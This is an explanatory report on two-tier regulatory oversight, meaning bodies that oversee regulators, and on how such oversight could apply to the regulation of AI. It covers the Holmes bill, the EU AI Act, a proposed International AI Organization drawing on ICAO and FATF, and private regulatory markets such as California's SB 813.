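# Regulating the regulators of AI: two-tier oversight and the evidence for it

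## What is a two-tier regulatory system?

In a two-tier regulatory system, one body oversees regulators, and those regulators oversee firms or professionals. Solicitors and barristers in England and Wales work under such a system, as do doctors and nurses across the United Kingdom. The overseeing body examines whether the regulators do their work properly and presses them to improve where they do not. It seldom deals with law firms or hospitals itself.

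In a two-tier regulatory system, a standing body judges whether a regulator is doing its job. For example, a hospital's emergency department might use an AI triage tool, which ranks how urgently new patients need a doctor based on their symptoms and vital signs. If the tool ranks elderly patients with unusual heart-attack symptoms too low, a health regulator has the duty to find this out by asking how the hospital tested the tool and looking at the error rates by age group, and then to order changes. But the regulator may employ nobody who can interpret those error rates. Its inspectors may simply note that a test report exists, or they may have grown too friendly with the hospital to ask hard questions. Patients cannot see any of this, so someone else has to check the regulator's work.

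The health regulator in this example is a frontline regulator, a body that authorises, inspects and disciplines firms or professionals. It is also a sectoral regulator, because it covers one industry, including the AI used in it. The body above it is an oversight regulator, which assesses and can correct regulators but does not normally supervise firms. The terms "frontline regulator" and "oversight regulator" come from British practice. *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), Richard Lloyd's official review of the overseer of legal regulators, places the "oversight regulator" between government and the "frontline" regulators.

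The main alternative is direct supervision, in which a public body examines firms without a regulator in between. The choice is partly about how to spend additional money. If a government is worried about triage tools, direct supervision means hiring engineers to test the tools, while a two-tier system means hiring people to test the regulator.

One reason to want a second tier is that a regulator may be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. Another is that it may lack skill. The two problems can look the same from outside, because in both cases few inspections may find anything wrong and few penalties may follow. An overseer that only counts penalties cannot tell a captured regulator from an incompetent one, or either from a good regulator of an industry that follows the rules.

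The best-known working examples are British and European:

| Field | Oversight regulator | Frontline regulators | Whom they regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services, England and Wales | Legal Services Board | Bodies that grew out of the professional associations, such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board | Solicitors, barristers and other lawyers |
| Health professions, UK, and social work, England | Professional Standards Authority | Ten regulators, such as the General Medical Council | Doctors, nurses, social workers and others |
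| Anti-money-laundering, UK | Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) | Professional body supervisors, the legal and accountancy bodies that check their members' defences against money laundering (22 when OPBAS began in 2018) | Lawyers and accountants |
| Financial services, EU | European Banking Authority, European Securities and Markets Authority, European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority | National financial supervisors | Banks, investment firms, insurers and pension funds |

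The tiers are roles, and one organisation can perform both. OPBAS is part of the Financial Conduct Authority, which is itself a frontline regulator of financial firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority oversees national supervisors and also supervises credit rating agencies directly.

Neither tier has to be public. Verbruggen and Havinga (2014), in *The Rise of Transnational Private Meta-Regulators*, describe a case in which both are private. The Global Food Safety Initiative, which European retailers founded in 2000, compares private food-safety standards with a common guidance document and recognises those that match. It had recognised ten by the time Verbruggen and Havinga wrote, and it writes no rules for food factories itself. For AI, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a public upper tier and a private lower one. Governments would license and audit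 private regulators, and companies would have to buy those regulators' services.

### Two meanings of meta-regulation

Academic writing on two-tier systems mostly uses the word "meta-regulation", which has two meanings that are easy to run together.

A two-tier system can mean one in which a single regulator oversees a firm's internal controls. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defines meta-regulation as deliberate efforts to get private firms to create their own internal regulations. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) presents it as an alternative to command-and-control rules, which take away a firm's discretion by threatening sanctions. In the triage case, the health regulator would require the hospital to write a procedure for testing AI tools, instead of prescribing a maximum error rate. It would then check that the procedure was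 sensible and that the hospital followed it.

*It runs in the family* (Gilad, 2010) groups meta-regulation, enforced self-regulation, management-based regulation and similar approaches under the name "process-oriented regulation". These approaches let organisations adapt rules to their own circumstances but hold them to account for their internal systems. Sharon Gilad's review of the research found that they tend to improve organisations' performance, though unevenly. She also discussed a more ambitious version, proposed by the legal scholar Christine Parker, in which regulators and firms learn as they go. Gilad expected this version to work best where regulators are unsure what to require or where non-compliance is entrenched, but only with a rare combination of high regulatory capacity, a stable agenda and political support. These findings concern how firms behave under a regulator, so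 they are not evidence about what happens when somebody oversees the regulator.

That is the other meaning, and the one this report is about. Grabosky's *Meta-regulation* traces both meanings to 1983, when the political scientist Michael Reagan applied the word to cost–benefit analysis of regulators' activity, and Gupta and Lad applied it to agencies that regulate an industry's self-regulation. Parker defines meta-regulation as "regulating the regulators", a definition that Verbruggen and Havinga take as the common core of the field. She counts public agencies, self-regulating companies and third-party gatekeepers as regulators, so her definition covers both meanings, though her research dealt mainly with companies.

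Verbruggen and Havinga add that the upper body need not oversee everything the lower one does. It might set criteria for how a regulator writes rules but not for how it enforces them, or the reverse. An overseer that reviews only the health regulator's rules could approve an excellent rulebook on triage tools without learning that nobody inspects the tools for compliance.

### How oversight works, step by step

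Scott, in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?*, divides regulation into three functions: setting norms, gathering information about behaviour, and correcting behaviour that departs from the norms. An oversight regulator applies the same functions to another regulator. The full cycle has seven steps, though no overseer follows all of them equally well.

1. The overseer publishes standards. The Legal Services Board's *Regulatory performance assessment framework* (2022) has three: a regulator should be well led, take an effective approach to regulation, and deliver its operations effectively. Each breaks down into numbered characteristics, one of which is that the regulator understands its market and looks for risks before they cause harm. For the health regulator, a standard might be that it can competently assess any AI tool on which clinical staff rely.

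2. It collects evidence. The Legal Services Board puts the burden on regulators, who must give assurance that they meet the standards. Its examples of suitable evidence include board minutes, complaints about the regulator, and the number of staff assigned to regulatory work set against the number of vacancies. The equivalent for triage tools would be a list of the hospitals that use them, the dates of inspections and the inspectors' qualifications.

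3. It tests a sample. Most of the evidence so far comes from the body under examination, so the overseer has to look behind it. It can reread case files, or it can carry out a back-check, an independent repeat of an inspection to see whether the first inspector reported truthfully and competently. The Professional Standards Authority reviews regulators' decisions on "fitness to practise", which settle whether a doctor or nurse may go on working. An overseer in the triage case might revisit five hospitals that the regulator had passed and run the tools on test patients.

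4. It judges. The Legal Services Board uses traffic lights, with a separate colour for each of its three standards, according to a trade-press report, Legal Futures' *SRA and BSB in the dock over inadequate performance*. Red means serious concerns that call for immediate action. This whole judgement, made periodically against published standards, is a performance assessment.

5. It publishes the result. Under the Professional Standards Authority's *Standards of Good Regulation* (2019), each regulator gets a yearly check and a public report. Publication matters most to an overseer with few other powers, since embarrassment may be the strongest sanction it has.

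6. It escalates if nothing improves. RUSI's *Supervising the UK AML Supervisors*, a commentary from a London security think tank, lists the powers that OPBAS received. It could give a professional body an official direction, censure it publicly and, in the last resort, recommend that the Treasury consider removing the body's anti-money-laundering role.

7. It replaces the regulator, or asks a minister to do so. The Legal Services Board has had a policy since 2011 on cancelling a body's designation as a licensing authority.

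The last step, removal, is harder in practice. In her RUSI commentary, Helena Wood asked where the lawyers and accountants would go if their supervisor lost its role or gave it up, and noted that the government had not revealed any plan for this. A regulator that knows nobody could replace it has less reason to fear removal, and the milder sanctions probably lose some force too.

Designers of a two-tier system must also decide at the outset whether every regulator should face the same standards. Uniform standards make the grades comparable, but a regulator with a few hundred members cannot produce the paperwork of one with many thousands. For this reason, the *Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* advised against a one-size-fits-all model and asked for oversight that recognises regulators' differing scale, role and capacity.

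### Other checks on regulators

Courts and elected legislatures oversaw regulators long before anyone built a second tier. Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a ‘Managerial’ Age*, call them the two classical controls on executive government. Courts act when somebody brings a case, and they mostly consider whether a decision was lawful. If the health regulator never looked at the triage tool, the patient may have no decision to challenge, and an inspection can be lawful but still bad. Legislatures can summon a regulator's chief executive, cut its budget or rewrite its statute, but their committees have many other subjects to cover, and few have the staff to reread inspection files.

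National audit offices come closer, because they do have the staff. They examine how public bodies spend money and what that spending achieves, and they usually report to the legislature. But an audit office covers all of government and may return to a given regulator only after several years. It generally recommends changes rather than ordering them, and it has no standards written for a particular kind of regulator.

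A coordination forum is a standing group in which regulators share information and align their work without power over one another. Hood and Scott distinguish four ways of controlling officials: oversight from a point of authority, mutuality (pressure from peers), competition (league tables, for instance) and contrived randomness, such as unpredictable rotation of staff, which makes corrupt deals hard to sustain. A forum relies on mutuality, while an oversight regulator relies mainly on oversight but also uses competition when it publishes comparable grades and contrived randomness when it picks its sample of files at random.

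In practice one body may try to do both jobs. The Legal Services Board convenes the regulators it assesses, and the *Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* told it to separate the two roles clearly, adopt protocols to protect its independence, and be explicit about which role it is playing in any meeting. The roles can conflict because a chief executive who admits in a friendly meeting that her inspectors do not understand AI tools gives evidence to the body that will assess her.

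### Regulation inside government

Two-tier systems are a small part of the oversight of public bodies by other public bodies. Hood, James and colleagues (1998), in *Regulation Inside Government*, judged that this oversight in the UK was comparable in scale to the regulation of business. It had grown sharply over two decades while public organisations in general had shrunk. Hood, Scott and colleagues (1999), in the book *Regulation inside government*, followed with a two-year study of the British inspectors, auditors, complaint-handlers and standard-setters who do this work.

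Hood and Scott count an organisation as a regulator if it meets three conditions: it tries to shape the behaviour of another organisation; it stands at arm's length, so that it sets general standards but cannot issue daily orders or redeploy staff at will; and it has an official mandate. Graham Mockler of the Professional Standards Authority told an interviewer for CLEAR (2026), an association of licensing bodies, that people sometimes call the authority a "meta-regulator" but that it is technically an oversight body and not a regulator. By Hood and Scott's test, however, it is a regulator that oversees other regulators.

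Hood and Scott sort these overseers into seven kinds, ranging from international bodies and parliamentary auditors to ombudsmen, anti-corruption commissions, prison inspectors, data-privacy regulators and private audit firms. They argue that all of them share certain problems, which an oversight regulator also faces. One is how much social distance to keep between the overseer and the overseen. An overseer of health regulators could recruit former inspectors, who know which files are likely to be weak, or outsiders, who owe nobody a favour. The sociologist Donald Black predicted that the closer an overseer is to the overseen, the more informal and sympathetic its treatment of them will be. Imperial China's Censorate took a strict approach, admitting only men without close relatives in the bureaucracy they would watch.

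Another problem is weak sanctions. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in 1977 that government regulates itself less effectively than it regulates business, because its overseers mostly cannot prosecute. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing offers only illusory assurance, since auditors check an organisation's controls and never observe the work itself. This concern is most serious when both kinds of meta-regulation are combined. An overseer may read reports about a regulator that reads reports about a hospital's testing procedure, while nobody in the chain runs the triage tool. Sampling and back-checks are the natural remedy, which is why the third step of the cycle matters so much. Hood and Scott took both criticisms seriously but pointed out that neither was supported by systematic evidence.

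The researchers also worried about the burden of oversight. In some parts of British government they found what they called a "double whammy", in which managers got more process rules and more oversight together. In theory, arm's-length oversight replaces detailed rules, giving managers discretion in exchange for reporting on results. A frontline regulator subject to both would have less time for inspections because it would spend more time documenting them.

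Hood and Scott also listed "regulating the regulators" among their unanswered questions, but they used the phrase one tier higher, to ask who assesses the overseers of government. The Ministry of Justice assesses the Legal Services Board, and before the 2026 review it had last done so in 2017.

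## Who would oversee the public bodies that regulate AI?

Three designs place an overseer above the public bodies that regulate AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed one for Britain in a private member's bill. The EU wrote another into its AI Act, and it is the only one of the three that is law. In 2023, a group of researchers proposed the third, an international organisation that would certify whole countries.

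| Design | Overseen bodies | Evidence the overseer sees | Response to a failing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes bill, UK (never enacted) | "Relevant regulators", with no list of them | Records from AI firms, but no right to regulators' files | None specified |
| EU AI Act (in force since 2024) | National authorities in 27 states | Reports on staff and money, notices of national measures, incident reports | Overrule certain measures, or sue the state |
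| International AI Organization (proposed 2023) | States' regulatory systems | Audits of laws and of the capacity to enforce them | Withhold a certificate, so that other states restrict trade |

### The AI Authority in Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes wrote his bill in response to a 2023 British government policy. The policy set out five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them with no legal duty to do so. In an article explaining the bill, Holmes drew on legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, to argue that this left large gaps. Many regulators cannot force a firm to hand over information about its algorithms. In recruitment, no regulator enforces the principles. He also reported that when another peer asked which regulators the policy covered, the minister replied that it was relevant to "a wide range of regulators" and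 that the policy papers had therefore named none.

The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2023), a bill archived by AGORA, would create an AI Authority with eleven functions, only some of which amount to oversight of regulators.

- **Oversight.** The Authority would ensure that relevant regulators take account of AI. It would monitor and evaluate how well the whole framework works, including how far the principles take effect. It would also analyse gaps in regulators' responsibilities, which is a weaker kind of check: it could reveal that nobody covers AI in hiring, but not that a health regulator inspects badly.
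- **Coordination.** It would align regulators' approaches, coordinate a review of existing legislation, support "sandboxes" (supervised trials of new products) and promote compatibility with foreign rules. The bill's verb for the first of these is "ensure", but a forum with no power over its members could attempt all four.
- **Other work.** It would assess AI risks across the economy, scan for new trends, educate businesses and the public, and accredit private AI auditors.

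The bill omits most of the steps in a working cycle of oversight. Its principles could serve as standards, but the duty to have regard to them falls on the Authority, not on the regulators. Nothing obliges a regulator to answer the Authority's questions or open its case files. The Authority could not grade, direct or formally censure a regulator, or start the process of replacing it.

The Authority would have stronger rights to information about companies than about regulators. Anyone training an AI system would have to send it a record of the third-party data they used. Businesses would have to let in auditors accredited by the Authority, though the bill does not require those auditors to send the Authority their findings.

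One clause would let the Secretary of State create offences and fines through regulations that both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. Ministers could also use regulations to change the Authority's functions, so a later government might make it a stronger overseer without a new Act. But ministers could also dissolve the Authority after a consultation, which would give it some reason to be lenient with a regulator they like.

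If no regulator were clearly responsible for tools like the faulty hospital triage tool, the Authority's gap analysis should reveal that. If the health regulator were responsible and neglected its duty, the Authority could publish a critical evaluation but do nothing more. This may be close to what Holmes intended, since he described the Authority as a "coordinating regulatory body". It would therefore be unfair to fault the bill for not creating a Legal Services Board for AI, but also a mistake to cite it as a plan for one.

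The Lords passed the bill. At its last stage in that House, on 10 May 2024, the minister thanked Holmes and described the government's own progress (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2024). The bill then went to the Commons but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election that summer. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no later activity. Private members' bills do not carry over between sessions, so this version lapsed when the session ended in 2026.

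### What the British government prefers

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, then dropped the plan. Its ministers now defend regulation "at the point of use", by the regulator of whichever sector uses the AI. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd argued for the government that regulators understand their own sectors, including the risks to consumers and the state of competition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Holmes asked her what happens in a field with no competent regulator. She answered that regulation always balances consistency against context, and that consistency does not always come first. That is a reasonable reply to a complaint about inconsistency, but it does not address the lack of a regulator.

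Baroness Alexander, from the government's side, asked whether ministers accepted the case for "an AI regulatory oversight body". Baroness Lloyd did not take this up, but she mentioned that in January 2026 the government had written to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. One letter went to the Legal Services Board, itself an oversight regulator. The letters resemble the evidence-gathering step of an oversight cycle, but a published plan mostly shows what a regulator intends to do, and someone would still have to check whether the regulator followed it.

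In the debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. Such a law would place a duty on regulators, which the bill surprisingly fails to do, without creating a second tier.

Since then the government has moved towards direct supervision, at least for AI's security risks. In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier factory laws had achieved little for lack of enforcement. A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the amendment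 as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment. All ten concern what the state can require of developers or offer to people harmed by AI, and none concerns a regulator that does its job badly.

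On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law of this kind. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a regulator were created. This objection concerns the supervision of foreign firms. It has much less force against a second tier, because a body that examined the 19 regulators who received letters would not need early access to any model. But most of the law's supporters are not asking for a second tier.

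### The EU AI Act: 27 sets of regulators and a Commission

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, and member states are responsible for most of the daily enforcement. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) outlines the Act's two official levels. At the national level, each state designates two frontline regulators: a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves the private organisations that certify products. At the Union level are the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission; the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative; an advisory forum; and a panel of scientists.

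The Board coordinates the national authorities and issues opinions and recommendations, but it does not command them. Since the states themselves sit on it, it works more like a forum than an oversight regulator. The Commission has more authority, but it neither appoints nor funds the national bodies. The AI Office regulates companies itself, starting with the makers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, so it belongs to both tiers, as the European Securities and Markets Authority does in finance.

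Every two years, each member state must report to the Commission on the money and staff its authorities have, and the Commission passes the reports to the Board for discussion. National authorities also notify the Commission when they restrict an AI system, and they forward reports of serious incidents. General EU product law adds peer reviews of market surveillance authorities, but only for those that volunteer. These channels would probably expose a severely understaffed authority, but they would be much less likely to expose a well-staffed one that approves whatever documents a vendor sends, because none of them includes a random sample of case files or a back-check.

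Even if it had the files, the Commission might struggle to judge them. Buscemi and colleagues point out that there are many metrics for properties such as bias and robustness, and no agreed threshold for compliance. Engineers and lawyers also have trouble checking each other's work. Two national authorities could use different measures to test the same triage tool for bias against elderly patients and reach opposite conclusions, both defensible. The Commission could not say that either authority had broken a rule until someone settled what the rule requires.

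The Commission has two main ways to correct a national authority. One is the Union safeguard procedure, which could apply if, for example, the French authority ordered a vendor to withdraw the triage tool.

1. The French authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of its order.
2. They normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act bans outright.
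3. If nobody objects, the order counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the tool too.
4. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the order breaks EU law, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the order was justified. It has six months from the original notice, or 60 days for a banned practice.
5. If the Commission upholds the order, every state must act on it. If not, France must withdraw it.

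This process corrects an authority that has acted, perhaps too harshly. It cannot start when an authority has done nothing, and a captured or unskilled regulator would probably do nothing. A diligent authority in another country could partly remedy this by restricting the same tool, which would oblige the inactive authority to follow. That works only for products sold in several countries, and only if at least one authority is paying attention.

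The other route is infringement action, which the Commission can take against a state that breaks any EU law. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and then takes the state to the EU's Court of Justice. A state that ignores the judgment can face fines in a further case. Data protection law also relies on national authorities, and the Court ruled against Germany in 2010, Austria in 2012 and Hungary in 2014 for failing to keep theirs independent. The German case took more than two years after it reached the Court. The faults in all three cases were easy for a court to establish, such as a statute that put the authority under government scrutiny or the early removal of its head. It would be far harder to prove that an authority habitually carried out shallow inspections.

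Infringement action suits the AI Act's most visible early failure, which is that most member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities. More have designated them since, but an authority also needs a national law that gives it investigators and the power to fine.

The AI Act also doesn't give the Commission the power that EU financial regulators have to step in when a national authority fails. If a national bank supervisor persistently ignores EU law, for example, the European Banking Authority can, as a last resort, address a decision to the bank itself.

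### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The regulation gave the AI Office exclusive competence over some AI systems, a change that Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence and enforcement* dates to 2 August.

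The transfer covers systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both, as well as AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which remain with other authorities: AI under EU product-safety legislation, certain high-risk uses, and AI in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. The AI Office also gained new investigative powers.

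The EU dealt with part of the risk of uneven national enforcement by taking work away from national authorities instead of examining them more closely. It now directly supervises chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, replacing up to 27 national regulators. A good argument for this is that only a few companies make these systems and few national authorities could hire people who understand them. But a national authority still supervises a triage tool that a medical software firm builds on someone else's model, and oversight of that authority is as limited as before.

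There is little enforcement to assess so far. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Under the Act, the Commission evaluates the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an overseer above national regulators. Its International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for compliance with agreed minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies. This would also protect trade secrets, because a country with leading AI laboratories would not have to admit foreign inspectors to them.

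To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, regulators would license the development of models above a threshold of computing power (they suggested 10^24 operations, to be adjusted over time), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation might also track where such chips are, to help it judge whether a government's account of its own industry was plausible.

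Certified states would punish an uncertified country by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could also refuse to sell it chips. International sanctions often fail because each state would rather leave the burden to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that went on trading with an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk. Enforcement would then happen by default, and avoiding it would take a collective effort. They concede that the system could collapse if a key state left and others followed.

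Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their AI firms for them, and Trager and colleagues suggest that these countries might be cheaper to certify. They probably would be, but partly because the organisation would be judging its own inspections, which fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. The proposal does assign certification and monitoring to separate organs, though under one governing body.

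The proposal draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Two of the three have long public records of grading states.

### ICAO's audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for civil aviation and audits how well states oversee their own airlines, airports and aircraft. Its auditors work through several hundred questions about laws, staffing, licensing, inspections and the handling of known safety problems. The share that a state answers satisfactorily is its "effective implementation" score. In the late 2010s the world average was roughly two-thirds. If auditors find that a state cannot properly oversee part of its aviation system, such as its airlines, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern".

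The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but other states can, as Trager and colleagues explain. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards.

In 2015, ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand's aviation regulator. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Within months the Thai government had replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, which then recertified the country's airlines. ICAO lifted the concern in 2017. This is good evidence that a published audit can make a government rebuild a regulator when market access depends on the result. It is weaker evidence that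 passengers became safer, because fatal crashes are rare and aircraft were improving everywhere during the same years.

The United States was near the other end of the scale, scoring a little over 90 per cent when ICAO audited it in November 2007. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had not properly understood what MCAS did, and a congressional investigation in 2020 severely criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

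The FAA could score highly and still fail because auditors of this kind check whether a regulator has legal powers, trained engineers and a procedure for certifying aircraft, and the FAA had all of these. They did not repeat the certification of a particular aircraft. The audit was also a decade old by then, and the 737 MAX did not exist when it was done. One case cannot show that the scores are worthless, and a country scoring 30 per cent may well be more dangerous to fly in than one scoring 90. But the scores seem more useful for identifying regulators that lack the basics than for finding a serious error inside a sophisticated one. That is discouraging for frontier AI, because the most advanced companies are in countries that could probably afford a regulator with an excellent score.

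Foreign regulators did help in the end. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, followed by the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The first regulators to act were responding to the crash, and used their power over their own airspace without waiting for an audit finding. The trade restrictions proposed by Trager and colleagues would be much blunter, because they are tied to a country's certificate rather than a particular product.

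### The Financial Action Task Force's evaluations

The FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its "mutual evaluations", a team drawn largely from other countries' authorities gives a state two sets of grades, one for having the right laws, measured against 40 recommendations, and one for results, measured against 11 outcomes, including whether supervisors work effectively. Trager and colleagues wanted their proposed organisation to assess outcomes in a similar way, which would partly address the weakness in the ICAO audits.

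Grading countries on outcomes as well as laws has revealed a large gap between the two. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But although 52 per cent of countries had the necessary laws for finding out who really owns companies, only 9 per cent of countries were effective at doing so.

The sanctions are two public lists of countries with weak controls, the grey list and the black list. Banks and investors react to these lists, often without any government ordering them to. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. That is a large effect for a body that cannot fine anyone, and it supports the idea that market access can discipline governments. It is also consistent with a 2022 study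 by Hoffman and others, cited by Trager and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims.

The FATF has acknowledged that some governments misused its standards to suppress charities and other non-profit groups. Powerful countries also seem to have less to fear from the FATF. In 2016 the United States received the lowest effectiveness grade for transparency about company ownership, but its other grades kept it off the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. Banks seem unlikely to shun the United States over this, and most countries seem even less likely to give up American AI because an auditor had refused a certificate.

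AI is also harder to control across borders than aircraft or bank transfers, because an aircraft has to land somewhere and a transfer has to pass through another bank. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods, and freely downloadable models have since made it harder still. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, and that they are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A customs officer has no practical way to tell whether a company used such a model to help design a product.

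### What became of the proposal

No group of states has founded the International AI Organization. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would set milestones and that states would agree on the structure within six months. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and an annual "global dialogue" on its governance, but neither audits states or issues certificates. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A certification scheme could start without the United States, but it would lack the largest AI companies and the most important source of chip export controls.

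Parts of the proposal are still under discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that Britain would explore how its hardware expertise could help to verify claims about how companies develop and run AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain might use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. A convention would need a way to check whether its members' regulators were enforcing it, and its negotiators could learn from the records of ICAO and the FATF.

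## Who oversees private AI auditors?

A government that cannot recruit enough engineers to inspect AI firms can leave the inspections to private auditors and concentrate on checking the auditors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out a detailed version of this idea, which they call regulatory markets. Such a market would regulate AI developers, including Anthropic.

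### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark begin with two weaknesses in how governments handle AI. Officials cannot turn a statute into technical tests as fast as the technology changes. Many governments therefore leave the details to private standards bodies, whose engineers then decide political questions, such as how to measure discrimination, without being accountable to voters.

Under their proposal, the government sets outcomes and private regulators devise ways to achieve them. The outcomes can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Every firm in the market must buy the services of a government-licensed private regulator, though it may choose which one and switch later. With the government's authorisation, the private regulator could impose requirements on its clients and collect fines from them.

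The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on results, because each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence. If no regulator ever loses its licence, firms will probably prefer the one that scrutinises them least.

Hadfield and Clark name three sanctions, which are conditions on a licence, suspension and revocation, but they don't lay down a procedure for imposing them. Applied to AI triage tools in hospitals, their examples suggest something like this:

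1. The government sets a maximum rate at which triage tools may miss heart attacks in elderly patients.
2. A private regulator shows that its testing methods can keep tools below that rate. It receives a licence, and hospitals sign contracts with it.
3. The licensing agency compares results across regulators. If one regulator's hospitals miss far more heart attacks than the others, the agency draws a random sample of their cases or tests the tools itself.
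4. If the regulator is at fault, the agency attaches conditions to its licence, then suspends or revokes it.
5. The hospitals move to another licensed regulator.

The last step works only if rivals can take on more clients. Helena Wood saw the same difficulty with Britain's professional body supervisors. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could cap each regulator's market share and keep the cost of switching regulators low. They also concede that a competitive market is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. The most advanced models come from a small number of companies.

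The third step works best for harms that happen often enough to count. In Hadfield and Clark's main example, an expert group licenses "red-teaming" companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. The intended outcome is high confidence that the model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. Ten years without an attack would be weak evidence that the red-teamers were any good, so the expert group would have to judge their methods. That takes scarce technical expertise, and Hadfield and Clark proposed the scheme partly because government has too few people with it. They accept that the scheme would ease the recruitment problem without removing it.

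They warn of two past cases in which private checking went ahead without adequate public oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, they judge that the FAA's supervision was badly underfunded.

### California's SB 813

Three American state laws passed in 2026 each take up part of the idea.

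| Law | Must AI developers hire an auditor? | Does the state vet auditors? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | No | Yes, if they apply for designation | Not specified |
| AB 1405, California | No | No, but they must register | The audited company |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Yes, large ones from 2028 | No | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy |

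SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, allows the state to designate private AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a status that recognises expertise in assessing AI risk. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and how they can lose the status. It sets no date for the first designation.

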